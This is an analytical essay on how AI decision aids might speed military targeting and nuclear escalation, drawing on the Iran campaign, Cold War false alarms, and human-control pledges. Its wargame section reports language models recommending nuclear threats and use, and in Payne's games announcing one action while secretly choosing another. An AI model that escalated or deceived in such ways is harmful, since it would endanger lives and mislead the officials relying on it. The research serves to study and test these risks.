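Officials value AI decision aids mainly for their speed, but critics fear that speed will widen wars. During the Iran campaign, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said the tools help American leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", according to the Arms Control Association. The tools could lead to escalation in at least three ways. Staff may have too little time to check each strike, or forces may act faster than political leaders can follow. An aid may also tend to recommend force, even when people take their time using it. A remedy for one of these problems may not fix the others. For example, extra reviewers would catch more bad targets but would not give a president longer to respond to a missile warning.

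### Less time to check each strike

Suppose a headquarters wants to strike 1,000 targets in 24 hours, roughly the pace of the first day in Iran, and keeps 20 reviewers on duty at all times. Together they have 28,800 minutes (20 × 24 × 60), or 28.8 minutes per target. Halving the staff leaves 14.4 minutes per target. If the headquarters keeps all 20 but requires three reviewers to check each target, each reviewer has 9.6 minutes per target.

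Real staffs review many fixed targets in the weeks before a war, so not all of the checking happens within the 24 hours. The calculation applies better to targets found during the fighting and to the final check before a strike.

An aid also rarely speeds up every stage equally. For example, if analysts propose 10 targets an hour and 20 reviewers, who spend 100 minutes on each target, can validate 12, the reviewers keep up. If an image classifier raises the number of proposals to 40 an hour, the reviewers still validate only 12, and the queue grows by 28 an hour. After 12 hours it holds 336 targets, which is 28 hours of work. Validation is now the slowest stage, so the pressure to go faster falls on the reviewers, whose job is to catch mistakes. The commander can wait, find more reviewers, drop the less important targets or shorten the check. To clear all 40 an hour, the same reviewers would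 have to spend 30 minutes on each target instead of 100.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* argues that in Iran, the Maven Smart System moved targets along faster than people could validate them. Its main evidence is the strike on the school in Minab. Haste probably contributed to that strike, but the incorrect record behind it had also passed several reviews in calmer years, so lack of time is only part of the explanation.

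A mistaken strike is most likely to cause escalation if it hits something the other side considers off limits, such as a head of government, a third country's embassy or a radar that also serves nuclear forces. If each strike carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a mistake, the chance of at least one would be about 10 per cent in 100 strikes and 63 per cent in 1,000. A slow campaign that hit all 1,000 targets would carry the same total risk, but its leaders could stop after the first mistake. In a fast campaign, hundreds more strikes may land before anyone knows about the mistake.

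Even terrible mistakes do not always widen a war. After NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China suspended military contacts with the United States but did not respond with force. Iran accepted a UN ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks after the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Hurried checking fairly clearly lets more errors through, but it is much less clear how often those errors lead to escalation.

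### Action faster than leaders can follow

Political leaders need time to consult ministers, allies and sometimes the enemy. Suppose they meet every six hours and their forces take three hours to get from a sighting to a strike, so the forces can complete two cycles between meetings. If a machine learning tool cuts the cycle to 20 minutes, they can complete 18, and so can an enemy with similar tools. The situation may have changed by the time the leaders meet to discuss it, and an offer to stop fighting may arrive after the next attack.

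Attacks that come too fast for an enemy to defend itself may also leave it too little time to concede. The Arms Control Association reports that, by the White House's count, US forces struck more than 2,000 command-and-control sites in the first 38 days in Iran. Destroying such sites makes it harder for an enemy to fight, but it can also cut its leaders off from the units they would have to restrain. Commanders can be very good at striking targets and still lack what the Economist's Shashank Joshi, quoted by Defense One, calls a "causal mechanism" connecting those strikes to the aims of the war.

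A false alarm during the Cold War shows how useful a few minutes of checking can be. On 9 November 1979, screens at the US air defence headquarters (NORAD), Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and ended the alert after about six minutes.

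On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. Engineers later traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's warnings to other headquarters. This equipment constantly sent test messages with zeros for the number of missiles, and the faulty chip sometimes turned the zeros into twos. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

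In both cases the sensors worked and the false data entered later, as often happens when old and new systems exchange records. Officers discovered the mistake because they could check the data against a source the fault had not affected. An AI aid could make that check in seconds, but it could also make the mistake harder to see if it merged the false data with everything else into one convincing picture and officers had no other source to consult.

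Officers also need enough time to check a warning. A missile launched from the Soviet Union took about 30 minutes to reach the United States, while one from a submarine near the coast might take 10. Officers who needed six minutes to check could do so easily in the first case but only barely in the second. A response designed to start automatically after two minutes would have begun before they finished. It also helped the officers of 1979 and 1980 that they were working in peacetime. A false warning would be much more believable during a war, when everyone expects an attack.

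American and Chinese security experts have described a scenario in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a military cyber operation. Washington or Beijing might then have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked it, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The experts belong to a dialogue that helps inform official talks. Their scenario is hypothetical and involves software that acts by itself, unlike a decision aid. But the staff who have to work out what happened might be using a decision aid.

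### AI in nuclear command and promises of human control

Governments disclose little about AI in nuclear command and early warning. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that his command was exploring AI to support decision-making, but that AI must never make the decisions. Automation in this field is older than machine learning. According to people who worked on it, the Soviet Union's Perimeter system could pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the leadership had stopped responding.

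Decision-support software can influence a decision about war without controlling any weapon. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) distinguishes several levels at which AI might contribute, from detecting vehicles in an image, to finding patterns in an enemy's movements or communications, to producing likely scenarios and recommending a response. The paper notes that bad advice at the highest level is nearly impossible to identify afterwards. If a government strikes first because software classified troop movements as preparations for an attack, nobody can establish whether the attack would have come. The government then has no reliable record of errors to help it judge how far to trust the software.

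All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have promised, in varying terms, to leave any decision about nuclear use to people, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle together in November 2024 (The News International, *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI*, 2026).

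In September 2026 two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, asked President Trump to get a commitment from Xi that humans would control launch decisions. They wrote that US policy already holds that AI must not weaken nuclear safeguards or remove people from decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). At the White House summit that month, Xi called for AI to stay "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The two leaders still agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

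Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the same interview, he described a narrower promise that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

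Bessent's broad version might cover a target list or a cyberattack, whereas the narrow one might cover only the decision to start a campaign. Even the broad version sets no minimum for how long a person must spend on the review or what evidence they must see. Defense One reports that Pentagon policy already requires people to select every target, yet US forces still hit the school in Minab. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images but can't use them to tell whether an officer read a recommendation before approving it.

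The experts in the US-China dialogue propose putting nuclear systems off limits, requiring human control over consequential cyberattacks and setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. A hotline would let one government quickly tell the other that an action was an accident. The other would still have to believe it, which is easier if both have already used the line for smaller incidents.

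### Wargames played by language models

Large language models can suggest actions as well as summarise data, so researchers have put them into simulated crises to see what they choose. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that are now several generations old. In each game, eight copies of one model ran eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. The nations chose from 27 actions, from negotiating trade to launching nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. Each model played 10 games in each of three scenarios, one beginning with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one without any conflict.

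The researchers scored every action by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for ordinary business, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. A nation that took one de-escalating step, postured once and launched one conventional attack in a day would score 30. No model showed a statistically significant decline in its scores over the two weeks. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26, and about 0.2 per cent of its actions were nuclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons in any scenario. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training did so in about 7 per cent of its actions.

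The scores depend partly on the researchers' weights, which count one nuclear attack as much as 15 acts of posturing. The instructions also encouraged conflict by giving some nations the goal of changing the world order and others the goal of preserving it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that simple changes to the instructions and settings reduced escalation in this kind of game. However, a 2025 follow-up found similar escalation in 12 newer models, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

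Rivera and colleagues had no human players to compare with the models. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts to play, in 48 teams, advisers to the US president in a wargame about a crisis near Taiwan. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate such teams in 80 games per configuration. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

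All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI weapon select targets. The experts were often aggressive too. Among teams that had taken de-escalating actions in the first move, an estimated 65 per cent of the expert teams acted aggressively in the second, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. The models were worst at imitating disagreement. Their simulated advisers kept up a "farcical harmony", and it made no significant difference whether the instructions described them as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. A commander who asked such a model to play a sceptical adviser might not have got an independent opinion.

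Newer models have played longer and more complicated games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three of them lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers that Payne used to rank them.

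| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row needs careful reading because Payne's simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more severe one, to represent accidents. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from these replacements, although it had already chosen extreme nuclear options. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. No model chose even a minimal concession in any game, so when the models de-escalated, they only reduced the violence.

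Payne's results on deadlines seem the most relevant to speed. GPT-5.2 rarely used tactical nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but used them in every game with a deadline. The deadline was a final turn, after which a loss became permanent, and it did not reduce the model's time to reason. The model's situation was therefore more like that of a leader facing certain defeat than that of a staff working in a hurry. Payne also used different crises for the games with and without deadlines, which may explain some of the difference.

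A simpler experiment supports the idea that a known ending encourages conflict. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports on 320 games between four models. War broke out in 65 per cent of the basic games and in all of the games in which the models were told there would be exactly 10 rounds. Game theory predicts this because a player has no future cooperation to protect in the last round, and once both players expect an attack then, they have less reason to hold back in the round before. When the models could communicate, war broke out in 42.5 per cent of games. This is modest support for a US-China hotline, since software playing an abstract game is very different from two governments in a crisis.

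In the largest test, in August 2026, Jensen and colleagues from CSIS and Scale AI gave eight models 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The models recommended threatening to use them much more often, from 8 to 22 per cent of the time depending on the model.

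The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear options was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

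Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to the same questions, so the models' threat rate of 8 to 22 per cent cannot show whether they are more aggressive than officials. The models also had to choose from a fixed list that left out options such as asking for more information or sending a private message. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time.

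### Why a simulation differs from a staff

In most of these games, the model plays the head of state. A headquarters would more likely ask it to summarise reports or compare plans, and a lawyer, an intelligence officer and a commander would see the result before anyone acted. The armed forces would also give it their own documents and instructions, which can change its behaviour. Jensen and colleagues say each such system needs its own tests.

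The effect of an aggressive model depends on how often people follow its advice. Suppose a staff would recommend a nuclear threat in 5 of 100 crises, and a model would recommend one in the same 5 and in 15 others. If the commander follows the model in a quarter of those 15 cases, the number of threats rises from 5 to about 9. If the commander always rejects its advice in those cases, the number stays at 5. Automation bias would increase the number of threats, while algorithm aversion would limit the rise.

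The games also do not capture what can happen when an officer repeats a question and the model's answer changes. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of independent runs, an officer who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that answer at least once (1 − 0.8^5). An officer who already favours a threat could then show the commander only that answer. Requiring staff to report every run would help, and would also show the commander how much the model's answers vary.

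A model can also influence a decision without recommending anything. A summary that leaves out an enemy's offer to talk, for example, makes force look more necessary. Project Ploughshares' warning about "cognitive compression" applies here too. The wargames give good reason to test models before they draft options for leaders, but they are weak evidence of what a staff using such a model would do, because nobody in them could ask a question, refuse the advice or look for a missing report.

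### The case that speed buys time

Supporters of faster analysis argue that it can make escalation less likely by giving leaders more time to decide. Suppose leaders have 30 minutes to respond to a warning and their staff need 20 of them to collect and compare the data, which leaves 10 minutes to think. If a machine learning aid does the staff's part in five minutes, the leaders have 25. They could use the extra time to call the other government, wait for another satellite pass or hear from an adviser who disagrees.

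Faster planning can also let leaders put off a decision. Under the 72-hour air tasking cycle, a government that wants the option of a large attack on Friday has to start preparing on Tuesday, and the enemy may notice. If planning took six hours, the government could continue negotiating until Friday morning. Slow preparation can also push leaders towards war. In the summer of 1914, European armies needed days or weeks to mobilise, and generals urged their governments to start early because an army that began late might not catch up. Historians disagree about how much this contributed to the First World War.

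Better information might prevent wars that start from a misunderstanding. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco envisage an aid that would alert a combatant commander to unusual behaviour by an adversary, assess the risk, and suggest ways to reduce it or deter an attack. They also note that software does not need sleep or suffer from stress, as officers do in a long crisis. If an aid detected that an enemy's tanks had moved without fuel trucks or field hospitals, it could help a government recognise the movement as an exercise.

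Faster decisions could also strengthen deterrence. A government is less likely to launch a surprise attack if it expects the defender to understand what is happening and respond in time to stop it. A defender confident of detecting a real attack in time also has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. Lamparth and colleagues oppose using current models as direct substitutes for human advisers, but accept that governments could use models to cheaply test many ways of deterring an opponent and avoiding unintended escalation.

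These arguments are strong for faster warning and analysis but weaker for faster strikes, because the benefit depends on leaders using the time the aid saves to think. In the 30-minute example, a commander could instead present a plan after five minutes and press for a decision after 10. Competition makes this more likely, because if each side fears that the other will use its saved time to strike first, both have a reason to act early and neither gains time to think.

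Deterrence also depends on what the other side believes the software can do. An aid that quickly finds mobile missile launchers helps a defender stop an attack, but a nuclear-armed opponent may see it as preparation for destroying its missiles on the ground. That opponent might spread out its launchers early in a crisis or give local commanders permission to fire, and either step would make an accident more likely. Software that helps verify a warning causes much less of this fear than software that speeds up a strike, even if both run on the same platform.

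### Evidence that would separate the two cases

If faster assessments give leaders more time to deliberate, a staff with a machine learning aid should deliver its assessment earlier, while leaders make more checks and decide no sooner than before. If faster assessments make escalation more likely, both the assessment and the decision should come earlier by about the same amount, and leaders should make fewer checks. Researchers could test this by giving teams of officers and officials the same ambiguous crises and giving a randomly chosen half of the teams an aid. Some crises should contain a false warning and others a real attack, because if every warning were false, a team that never responded would look ideal.

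The researchers would need to record when each team received its assessment, when it took its first irreversible step, how many independent sources it consulted and how far it escalated. Both sides should have human players, so that the people receiving threats can feel fear. A third group could receive the aid but be required to use any saved time for deliberation. If that group escalated less than the others, the problem would lie more in how headquarters use the time than in the software.

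Such an experiment would have to be large. If 30 per cent of teams without an aid escalated and 45 per cent of teams with one did, researchers would need about 160 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Lamparth and colleagues had 48 teams in total, and at their team size, 320 teams would require more than 1,400 experts. A smaller study could reliably detect only a very large effect.

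Armed forces already have some of the relevant records. Analysts could use Maven's logs from the Iran campaign to measure how long each target waited for approval, how often a reviewer stopped a strike, and whether reviewers stopped fewer strikes as the daily number of strikes rose. They would have to adjust for the kind of target, because commanders usually strike the best-prepared targets first. Records of political meetings could show whether leaders received assessments sooner and what they did with the extra time. For nuclear warning, operators could replay the faulty data of 1979 and 1980 on a system disconnected from the live network. They could then measure how long a crew takes to recognise each false alarm with and without the new aid.
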